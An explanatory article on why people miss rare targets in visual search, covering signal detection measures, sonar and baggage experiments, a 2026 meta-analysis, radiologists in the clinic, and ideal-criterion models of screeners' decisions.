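# Why people miss rare targets in visual search, and whether inserting artificial targets helps

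## What is a rare-target search, and how is performance in it measured?

A rare-target search is a visual search for something that most of the searched material does not contain. Psychologists usually call it low-prevalence search. An airport screener looks through X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and explosives, but nearly every bag has none. A radiologist checks mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, from women who mostly do not have cancer. A military analyst watches hours of drone video in case a particular vehicle leaves a compound.

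People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

### How rare the targets are

Prevalence is the share of searched items that contain a target, where an item may be a bag, a scan or a video clip. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, counted 6,678 firearms in carry-on bags in 2024 (TSA, 2025). TSA's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) puts the number of carry-on items at more than 2 billion, so the prevalence of guns was roughly three per million items, or one in 300,000. A screener who looked at 1,000 bags every working day would find a gun about once every 300 working days. TSA (2025)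 gives a higher rate, 7.4 firearms per million, because it counts passengers, who bring more than two items each. Traffic has not shrunk since 2024. McNeill (2026), then running the agency, told Congress in *Oversight Hearing* that the total for 2025 was 2.1 billion carry-on bags.

The estimate covers only the guns that officers found, so the true prevalence of guns is somewhat higher. Screeners also look for other prohibited items, so the combined prevalence of all targets must be higher still.

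Cancers are far more common in screening mammograms than guns are in bags, though still rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. In the Australian state of New South Wales, readers found 7,366 cancers in about 1.2 million digital screens between 2006 and 2016, or 6.11 per 1,000, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. The rate there was 8.94 per 1,000 at a woman's first screen and 5.65 at later ones. These figures, too, leave out the cancers that readers missed. Wolfe cites an estimate that screening misses 20–30% of breast cancers. If that held in New South Wales, the true prevalence there would be nearer 8 per 1,000.

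There is no comparable number for the drone analyst. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) lists military surveillance as a low-prevalence search, alongside airport security and radiology, but gives no rate for it. One difficulty is that video has no natural unit to count. If an hour of footage contains one ten-second event that matters, prevalence is 100% when the whole hour is one item, but 1 in 360 when each ten-second clip is an item. Calculating a rate also requires knowing what the footage really contained. An officer can open a suspicious bag and a pathologist can examine a biopsy, but an analyst can rarely visit the filmed site to check. What counts as a target also changes from one mission to the next, and armed forces have little reason to publish their counts.

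Machine filters and inserted targets can also make the prevalence a searcher sees differ from the prevalence in the incoming material. A machine filter is an algorithm that selects which items a human reviewer sees. An inserted target is an artificial target that software places among real material and keeps track of. At airports, for example, threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of weapons.

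### Four outcomes, and the trouble with accuracy

A searcher's yes-or-no decision about whether an item contains a target has four possible outcomes. If the item contains a target, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If it doesn't, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of items *with* a target, and the miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of items *without* a target. When targets are rare, most items have no target, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

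Misses are the hardest of these outcomes to count outside the laboratory. A "yes" normally leads to a further check, which shows whether it was a hit or a false alarm, but no check follows a "no". Wolfe points out that when a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may leave the clinic, and a researcher would never learn of the error. Records from real-world searches therefore tend to mix misses with correct rejections.

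The obvious summary of performance, the percentage of all decisions that are right, fails badly here. At 1% prevalence a person who says "no target" every time, without looking, is right 99% of the time. The reason is plain once accuracy is written out:

accuracy = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At 1% prevalence, the hit rate has a weight of only 1% in overall accuracy. The other 99% depends on how often the searcher correctly rejects items without a target. Accuracy can therefore rise while the searcher finds a smaller share of the targets, as the worked example below shows.

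### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate alone is also a poor guide, because a searcher can raise it by saying "yes" more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the detection of faint sights and sounds, deals with this by splitting performance into two quantities. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the basic model. Every item gives the searcher some evidence that a target is present. The amount varies, because a hairdryer can look like a gun and a gun seen end-on can be hard to recognise. On a plot of how often each amount of evidence occurs, items without targets form one bell curve, and items with targets form another that lies further to the right but overlaps the first. The searcher sets a cut-off and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

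Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well the searcher tells targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say "target". The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, commonly measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A searcher with a higher c demands more evidence, and so misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms. Researchers call a high criterion conservative and a low one liberal.

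Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit and false-alarm rates are enough to recover both quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Ninety per cent lies to the left of a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(90%) is 1.28. The curve is symmetric, so z(10%) is −1.28.

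The formulas follow from the picture if the non-target curve peaks at −d′/2, the target curve peaks at +d′/2 and the cut-off is at c. The hit rate is the proportion of the target curve beyond the cut-off, so z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c. The false-alarm rate is the same proportion for the non-target curve, so z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′. Adding them gives −2c, so c is the sum of the two z-scores multiplied by −1/2.

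Take an invented screener who reports 90% of the bags that contain a target and 10% of those that do not. Then d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56, and c is 0. Now suppose that the screener becomes more cautious about saying "target" while seeing exactly as well as before. With d′ still at 2.56 and c at 0.6, z(hit rate) falls to 0.68, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 75%. At the same time z(false-alarm rate) falls to −1.88, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Over 10,000 bags at 1% prevalence, the results look like this, with a screener who never reports anything for comparison:

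| Searcher | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2.56, c = 0 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 | 90.0% |
| d′ = 2.56, c = 0.6 | 75 | 25 | 297 | 9,603 | 96.8% |
| Always "no target" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99.0% |

Misses go up two and a half times, and accuracy improves by nearly seven percentage points. The cautious screener spares almost 700 passengers a needless bag search but misses 15 more targets. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful a missed target is compared with a needless search, which neither d′ nor c measures.

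We can tell from d′ and c what kind of change has taken place. A hit rate of 75% could also come from a screener with a worse machine, who finds 75% of targets but also stops 25% of harmless bags. That screener has a c of 0 and a d′ of only 1.35. Better images or more training might help a screener with a low d′, but it is less clear that they would help one who sees well enough but has become reluctant to report targets.

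Both measures have weaknesses that matter more when targets are rare. The simple formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide; if they are not, a shift in the criterion alone can alter the calculated d′. Any one reader's hit rate also rests on few cases, because at the New South Wales rate a researcher would need more than 16,000 ordinary screens to collect 100 detected cancers. And if a searcher finds every target, or never raises a false alarm, z becomes infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a standard adjustment, replacing a perfect score on N items with 1 − 1/(2N) and a score of zero with 1/(2N), so someone who finds 20 targets out of 20 receives a hit rate of 97.5%. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the estimate of d′ depend partly on the number of targets shown.

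### Rarity and time on watch

People who monitor for rare events also tend to miss more of them as the hours pass. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they studied it decades before they studied prevalence in visual search. The research began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for the blips that marked German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, recounts that these observers missed more and more of the signals as a flight went on, although they were well trained and plainly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took up the question. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* dates the start of his work to 1943.

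Mackworth built the Clock Test to simulate the radar watch in a laboratory. People watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In their history of the field in *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or information about performance could reduce or abolish the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

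A long watch for something rare can produce both the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect, and both result in missed targets. Researchers measure the vigilance decrement by comparing early and late parts of the same watch, and the low-prevalence effect by comparing searches in which targets are common with searches in which they are rare. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun examined both time on watch and target frequency in a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Every two seconds people saw a row of six disks, and the target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. Targets appeared in 2% to 36% of rows. Hit and false-alarm rates were both lower when targets were rarer, and both tended to decline during the session. Averaged across the different target rates, d′ did not change with time.

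That result suggests that people on a long watch become more conservative without losing any ability to see the target. Researchers have argued about this since the 1960s. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in most of the conditions it covered. Critics later replied that many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is already near zero, a searcher who becomes more conservative gets fewer hits but can hardly make fewer false alarms, so the calculated d′ falls even though sensitivity hasn't changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact occurs, but don't think it justifies dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity.

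Donald Broadbent, one of the first to apply signal detection theory to vigilance, concluded in 1971 that detection declines over a watch when signals are brief, but not when they stay in view. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it, and a screener can usually stop the belt. A vehicle crossing a live video feed may be gone in seconds, so the drone analyst's task is more like that of Mackworth's radar observers than the radiologist's or the screener's is.

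## How much more often do people miss targets when they are rare?

In the 1960s, the US Navy had a version of Mackworth's radar problem with sonar. A sonar operator has to watch a noisy display for weak echoes that may not come for days, without raising many false alarms. The Navy wanted to know how weak an echo an operator could still detect, but most laboratory tests put a signal in about half of the displays. TRACOR, a contractor, therefore measured how much worse people did when signals were rare. In *The Effect of Signal Incidence on Detectability*, Young (1968) reported that observers missed 18% of signals when one display in ten had a signal, and 52% when one in a thousand did.

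### The sonar experiment

Sixteen men aged 18 to 23 watched film strips of a simulated sonar display. All had been observers for TRACOR before, but always with signals in about half of the frames. Each strip had 150 frames, shown at six a minute, and after each frame the observers wrote down whether it had contained a signal. Signals appeared in 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of frames, with the same average strength relative to the noise. Young used 30 signals at every rate so that the results would be equally precise. This took two strips at 10% but 200 strips, or 30,000 frames, at 0.1%. At the lowest rate, the gap between signals could be anywhere from ten seconds to a week.

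Young also held the false-alarm rate steady. People in such experiments can easily drift into reporting nothing at all, so Young trained the observers to make one or two false alarms per strip, a rate of about 1%. The only feedback they got was on whether they were keeping to this rate.

After the first experiment Young repeated the three higher rates with weaker signals:

| Frames with a signal | Stronger signals: detected | d′ | Weaker signals: detected | d′ |
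|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.0% | 3.21 | 51.4% | 2.31 |
| 5% | 67.5% | 2.79 | 35.5% | 1.95 |
| 1% | 53.0% | 2.40 | 25.5% | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 48.4% | 2.28 | not tested | not tested |

When signal prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, the detection rate dropped by 29 percentage points for the stronger signals and 26 for the weaker ones. Proportionally, the drop was larger for the weaker signals, where observers lost half of their detections, compared with about a third for the stronger ones.

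The 0.1% result is harder to interpret than the others. Observers saw the 10%, 5% and 1% strips in random order over about ten days, so they could not tell how common signals would be in the next strip. They saw the 0.1% strips later, in a separate phase of 50 two-hour sessions with 600 frames each. Practice may have improved their detection, or tedium may have worsened it, and they had plenty of time to learn that signals were very rare. Each detection rate is also based on only 480 decisions (16 observers each judging 30 signals), which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so the drop from 53% at 1% to 48% at 0.1% could easily be chance.

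Young also had data for signals in half of the frames, but left those data out. In most cases the observers had made too many false alarms or detected fewer signals than they did at 10%. Young attributed this to frequent signals not challenging the observers enough.

Since hits fell while false alarms stayed near 1%, d′ fell as well. Young concluded that rarity had the same effect as weakening the signal. Most later researchers have found that sensitivity hardly changes with prevalence, and the false-alarm quota might explain the difference. Rarity normally lowers false alarms along with hits. If Young's observers filled their quota with near-random guesses, they would have kept their false-alarm rate up without gaining many hits, and the calculated d′ would have fallen even if they could see as well as before. The observers recorded only "yes" or "no", not how sure they were, so this can't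 be checked.

The two ways of measuring a criterion also lead to different conclusions about how it changed. Young measured the cut-off from the peak of the noise curve, and it stayed close to 2.3 standard deviations. But c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves towards the noise curve as d′ shrinks. By that measure the observers became more conservative, with c rising from about 0.7 at 10% prevalence to about 1.2 at 0.1%.

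### Baggage search without a time limit

Young's frames disappeared after ten seconds, so observers may have missed some signals because their attention lapsed while the frame was showing. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner removed the time limit in a 2005 experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among other everyday objects. The objects were partly transparent and overlapped on a noisy background, rather like the contents of a bag in an X-ray image. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer decided whether it contained a tool.

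Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, although the tools were no harder to see.

This short paper started most of the modern research on the subject. In 2025, Caruso and colleagues went through 782 articles that cited it, plus articles from other literature searches, to find experiments whose results they could combine.

### Sixty-two comparisons combined

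Their meta-analysis, published in July 2026, is the largest so far. They looked for experiments that compared low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) and let them calculate both d′ and c. They found 62 such comparisons in 29 publications. The tasks included finding a letter T among Ls, reading medical images and checking simulated X-ray images of bags.

A change of 0.4 in c may be large in one experiment and unremarkable in another, depending on how much the participants differ among themselves. Caruso and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

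g ≈ (average at medium prevalence − average at low prevalence) ÷ standard deviation

The full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Psychologists conventionally call a g of 0.8 large.

For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The minus sign means c was higher, or more conservative, at low prevalence. If criteria follow a bell curve, this g means about 96% of people searching for rare targets were more conservative than the average person searching for common ones.

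We can't work out from a g of −1.80 alone how many more targets people missed, because that also depends on the standard deviation of c. A screener with a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0 misses 10% of targets. If the standard deviation of c among screeners is 0.2, a g of −1.80 means that c rises by 0.36 and the screener's miss rate rises to 18%. If the standard deviation is 0.3, c rises by 0.54 and the miss rate rises to 23%. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with larger increases, from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

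For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so people may have been slightly worse at telling targets from non-targets when targets were rare, or there may have been no difference. The results also varied a good deal between experiments. Caruso and colleagues calculated prediction intervals, which give the range where the result of a new study would probably fall. For sensitivity, the range was −0.66 to 0.92, so a single experiment could well show a clear loss of sensitivity, as Young's did. For the criterion, it was −3.50 to −0.10, so nearly any new study should show a conservative shift, but the shift could be anywhere from tiny to very large.

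The shift tended to be larger when the gap between the two prevalence levels was wider, with each extra ten percentage points adding about 0.54 to the size of g. It also tended to be larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Compared with no feedback, this added 0.97, though the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues fitted 24 models of such predictors, including those for sensitivity, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would look significant by chance. Still, feedback was the factor they had set out to study, and they had predicted the direction of its effect.

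They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). Wolfe and others had already found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. Time limits and the kind of image made no reliable difference either. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017) had reported smaller shifts for simulated baggage, but it included only 37 effects from 13 publications, and the pattern did not hold in the larger set.

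The evidence for the direction of the criterion shift is stronger than the evidence for its size. Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, as would happen if small experiments with weak results often went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the experiments are a likelier cause, and that a few missing studies could not cancel out an effect this strong. That seems right, but if studies are missing, the true average could still be smaller than 1.80. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the original papers did not report enough data. However, when an experiment tested the same people at both prevalence levels but did not report how their scores were correlated, Caruso and colleagues treated the scores as coming from separate people, which makes g too small.

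Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in airports. The inclusion criteria excluded anything below 1%, a range few researchers have studied anyway.

### Radiologists in the clinic

Radiologists reading real mammograms have far stronger reasons to be careful than laboratory volunteers, who know that missing a picture of a hammer harms no one. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss rare targets too.

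Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 old mammograms, under fictitious names, into the routine screening work of a large academic hospital. Fifty showed cancer, and 50 came from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years. This raised the prevalence of cancer in the clinic from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each test case went to one of them. None reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. This time, half of the cases showed cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

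The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and an average of 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. At least one of the six laboratory readers found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found the same seven. The radiologists had fewer false alarms in the clinic, where they recalled 20% of the healthy women, compared with 27% in the laboratory. One would expect this if they were more cautious about recalling women in the clinic, but the difference could be chance.

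The clinic's miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. It also isn't an estimate of the hospital's general miss rate. The radiologist who chose the cases deliberately included cancers of varying difficulty, and some of the mammograms were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, when the original reader had judged them normal.

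The criterion (c) calculated from the pooled rates was higher in the clinic, where cancers were rare, than in the laboratory (about 0.16 compared with −0.28). But sensitivity (d′) was lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79, so a change in criterion may not be the only cause of the additional misses. These figures are rough because they combine readers who probably differed in both skill and caution.

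The setting could have affected how many cancers the radiologists missed, because they were at work in one half of the study and in an experiment in the other. Evans and colleagues considered this unavoidable. If they had raised the prevalence in the clinic even to 10%, the staff would have noticed immediately, and a laboratory test at 1% would have needed some 5,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers. They also argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients appeared to be real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

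In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found that nine experienced radiologists had read mammograms better in the clinic than when they re-read them in the laboratory, and had differed less from one another in the clinic. If the same was true of the radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested, the laboratory made them worse, and the comparison understates the effect of rarity. But Gur and colleagues also enriched their laboratory sets with abnormal cases, and this evidently did not make the radiologists better overall. The high prevalence might have led them to find more cancers but also raise more false alarms, which would not show up as better performance.

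Earlier laboratory work fits this reading. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's group found no effect of prevalence on how well radiologists separated normal from abnormal images, whatever their criterion. The group later reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that suggested a shift in criterion.

### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

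Studying very rare targets requires an enormous number of searches. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) took theirs from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for prohibited items in simulated X-ray images of luggage. They used more than 20 million searches from December 2012 to March 2013, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). The game had 78 kinds of prohibited item. According to iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening*, the analysis covered only "elite" players, who had already come across all of them.

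Thirty of the items appeared in less than 0.15% of bags. Players missed these 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags.

Half of the bags in the game contained a prohibited item, so players had good reason to expect one. A general reluctance to say "yes" therefore cannot explain why they did so badly on the rare items. Their performance depended on how often each *kind* of item appeared. Medical Xpress quotes Mitroff's conclusion that searchers gave low priority to the kinds they seldom saw.

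This matters for real searches because some targets can be much rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. Airport screeners find pocket knives far more often than guns. In mammography, a single sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself, as Mitroff explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs put the rate of cancer at about 0.5%, but one sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

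Detection rates in the game were roughly logarithmic in frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The fitted curve accounted for 92% of the variation in detection rates between items. This close fit does not prove that rarity caused all of the misses, because the experimenters did not assign the frequencies at random. If the game's designers tended to make obscure or hard-to-see objects rare, some of the difference would come from the objects themselves. Players had also had more practice with the common items. And Smithsonian Magazine points out that Mitroff and Biggs did not test professional screeners, who have more training than players and much more to lose.

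### What happens at three guns per million bags?

There are roughly three guns per million carry-on items at US airports, which makes them hundreds of times rarer than the 0.15% cut-off in the game. The available curves predict very different miss rates for targets that rare.

Young found that detection fell in nearly a straight line as signals became rarer, and the line ended at a detection rate well above zero. If that pattern holds, making targets rarer than 0.1% has little further effect. The meta-analysis implies much the same, because the criterion shift depended on the gap between the two prevalence levels in percentage points. Going from 1% to three per million widens that gap by less than one point, which would add only about 0.05 to g. On the logarithmic curve from *Airport Scanner*, by contrast, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers detection as much as going from 1 in 100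 to 1 in 1,000. Because officers do find guns, that curve must flatten out somewhere before detection reaches zero.

Both patterns may be right. Young used one kind of signal and varied how often it appeared. In the game, targets were always common, but some kinds appeared more often than others. A gun at a checkpoint is rare in both senses, because most bags contain nothing prohibited and most of the prohibited items that turn up are not guns. None of these studies measured how often people miss targets that are rare in both senses.

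A screener who comes across a real gun about every 300 working days would need more than a century to see 100, so waiting for them would not be a practical way to measure how much more often people miss rare targets.

### Applying the numbers to real work

The conservative shift itself should carry over to real work. It appeared in nearly all kinds of search that researchers tried, professionals were not reliably immune to it, and the results from the mammography clinic fit it. So a test in which half of the images contain a target will probably overstate how well people find targets on the job. The radiologists missed about one in eight cancers of this kind in the laboratory session, but nearly one in three in the clinic.

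Individual miss rates don't generalize to other search tasks, because they depend too much on how hard the targets are to see. When signals appeared in 10% of frames, Young's observers missed 18% of the stronger signals and 49% of the weaker ones.

The ratio of the miss rate for rare targets to the miss rate for common ones also depends on the difficulty of the task, so rarity doesn't always make people miss four times as many targets. Suppose that c rises by 0.54 for two screeners who both start at 0. If one has a d′ of 2.56, misses rise from 10% to 23%, a factor of 2.3. If the other has a d′ of 1.35, misses rise from 25% to 45%, a factor of 1.8. The second screener misses more additional targets even though the ratio is smaller. A manager who wants to know how many targets staff are missing has to measure it with the targets and images the staff work with.

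Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments with feedback after every trial may also exaggerate the effect compared with many workplaces, where people get little or no feedback. But the effect can occur without feedback on every answer. Young told observers nothing about the signals they had missed, and they still missed far more when signals were rare.

The sonar experiment is also the closest of these to a drone analyst's work, because the frames went by at a fixed pace, the sessions were long and days could pass between signals. But each frame was a still picture unrelated to the one before, and every signal was of the same simple kind. An analyst following a vehicle through moving footage has more time and context to recognise it, but also has many more kinds of event to look for.

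## Why do people miss rare targets?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare partly because doing so can be sensible. When nearly every bag is harmless, a screener who stops bags on weaker evidence catches very few extra targets and stops many more harmless bags. A perfectly rational screener would therefore require stronger evidence as targets became rarer, and signal detection theory specifies how much stronger.

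### What an ideal searcher would do

Suppose that a searcher knows the prevalence, p, and wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Saying "target" is the better choice when

(chance of a target) × (cost of a miss) > (chance of no target) × (cost of a false alarm)

The chance of a target depends on how common targets are and on what the searcher sees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

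odds of a target = [p/(1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the height of the target curve divided by the height of the non-target curve at the amount of evidence the searcher has. Putting the two formulas together, the searcher should say "target" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ multiplied by the position on the evidence scale, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. The best criterion is therefore

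c = ln(β)/d′

For the earlier screener with a d′ of 2.56, if prevalence is 1% and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 99 and the best c is about 1.8. With that c, the screener misses 70% of targets and stops only one harmless bag in a thousand, making about 80 mistakes over 10,000 bags. The same screener would make 1,000 mistakes with a c of 0, and 100 by never reporting anything.

Few people would say that missing a gun is no worse than searching a harmless bag. The next table shows the best criterion when misses matter more:

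| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best c at 50% prevalence | Targets missed | Best c at 1% prevalence | Targets missed | Harmless bags stopped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1.8 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 10 | −0.9 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 35% | 1.5% |
| 99 | −1.8 | 0.1% | 0 | 10% | 10% |

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity of targets at 1% prevalence. The best c is then 0, so the screener has no reason to lean towards "no target". With the same weighting and a target in every second bag, the best c would be −1.8. In every row, the best c rises by 1.8 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The weighting therefore affects where the criterion should be, but not how far it should move when prevalence changes.

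A conservative shift is not in itself an error. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans and colleagues, who tested the radiologists in the mammography clinic, thought the effect was "probably adaptive" under most circumstances, though perhaps not in medical screening.

Those radiologists shifted much less than the formula recommends. Their c rose by about 0.44 between the laboratory and the clinic, whereas an ideal searcher with their laboratory d′ of 1.79 would have raised it by about 2.6. Their laboratory criterion would be ideal if missing a cancer were about 1.7 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and their clinic criterion would be ideal if it were about 80 times as bad. The stakes did appear higher in the clinic, but a more likely explanation seems to be that people adjust too little to large changes in prevalence.

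The effect becomes a problem when searchers' criteria don't reflect how bad each kind of error is for the people who depend on them. A laboratory volunteer, for example, finishes sooner by answering quickly. At an airport with three guns per million bags, a c of 0 is ideal only if missing a gun is about 330,000 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. The public may accept that ratio, but a screener with a long queue may act as though it were lower. Incentives do seem to matter, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reported that reward diminished the low-prevalence effect.

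The formula also assumes that the searcher has already taken in all the evidence. But looking takes time, and more time on a bag can only help if the bag contains a target. All else equal, the expected benefit of an extra second is one-fiftieth as large at 1% prevalence as at 50%. When targets are rare, a sensible searcher would therefore spend less time on each bag, as well as require more evidence before reporting a target.

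### A stricter standard and an earlier stop

When targets are rare, people seem both to become less willing to report one and to give up searching sooner. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually changed prevalence during a session. People's criterion for reporting a target and the time they took to say "no target" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not.

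A single criterion for the whole image can't easily explain this pattern, because it governs what people answer and not when they stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that a search runs through a loop with two thresholds:

1. The searcher's attention settles on one item in the image.
2. The searcher weighs the evidence that this item is a target. If it exceeds the criterion, they say "target" and the search ends.
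3. If it does not, they either give up or carry on. A signal to stop builds up as the search continues, and when it reaches the quitting threshold, they say "no target".
4. Otherwise they move on to another item and repeat the process.

When targets are rare, the criterion in step 2 goes up and the quitting threshold in step 3 comes down. Both changes increase misses. For example, if a bag holds 12 objects, one of them a gun, a searcher who inspects all 12 and recognises a gun 90% of the time misses 10% of guns. If the searcher instead stops after nine objects chosen at random and, with a stricter criterion, recognises only 85% of the guns inspected, the hit rate falls to 75% × 85%, or about 64%. The searcher now misses about 36% of all guns, with 25% never inspected and 11% inspected but rejected.

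Searchers appear to set the quitting threshold partly by how long earlier targets took to find. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (2022), the experimenters tracked people's eyes and secretly added a target to the display partway through the search. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner, or 25% faster, than in a control experiment without delayed targets. They also looked at fewer items before giving up than people whose targets appeared after four seconds. The result shows how readily people learn to stop early, although the experimenters varied the time to find a target and not the prevalence.

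### Targets never looked at, and targets looked at but rejected

Eye tracking can distinguish the two kinds of miss. If the searcher never looks at the target, the search was incomplete. If the searcher looks at it and still says "no target", the evidence fell short of their criterion for reporting one.

Peltier and Becker (2016) tracked people's eyes at high, medium and low prevalence. As prevalence fell, people more often looked at a target and failed to recognise it, as we would expect if they applied a stricter standard to each item. Even so, incomplete search caused more of the misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that at 10% prevalence, people had never looked at the target in 76% of misses.

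That figure is a share of all misses at low prevalence, including those that would occur even if targets were common. The share also varies with the task. In radiology, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of missed cancers to incomplete search, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017). Radiologists can also look at a tumour and fail to recognise it because it resembles healthy tissue.

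Peltier and Becker's participants also looked at distractors (the non-target items) more briefly, and at targets for longer, when targets were rare. Ordinary signal detection theory doesn't model viewing time, so they used a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up moment by moment until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor". When targets are rare, the process starts nearer the "distractor" boundary. The evidence then has less distance to cover for a distractor and more for a target, so random fluctuations are more likely to carry a target to the wrong boundary first. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) explains decisions about individual items in the same way, and adds early stopping as a separate cause of misses.

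### Pressing the wrong key out of habit

Someone who has answered "no target" 50 times in a row may press that key again before noticing that the new display contains a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many misses of rare targets were slips of this kind, in which searchers saw the target but had already pressed the key.

In one experiment, 20 young adults looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Only ten of them could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer. Nobody received feedback, so anyone who corrected a miss must have noticed it unaided.

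| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, corrections removed more than half of the misses. Almost all corrections (94%) were of misses rather than false alarms. Response times also suggested that people without a correction key sometimes realised their mistake. Their responses were 231 milliseconds faster before a miss than before a hit, and they slowed down by 161 milliseconds after a miss.

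Fleck and Mitroff's data are too weak to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct their responses. Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real increase.

The tools were also fairly easy to recognise, because the objects did not overlap. Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe replied in 2009 with a study using simulated X-ray images of luggage, in which objects overlap. A correction key did not remove the effect in this harder search. That makes sense, because people can correct a miss only if they have seen the target.

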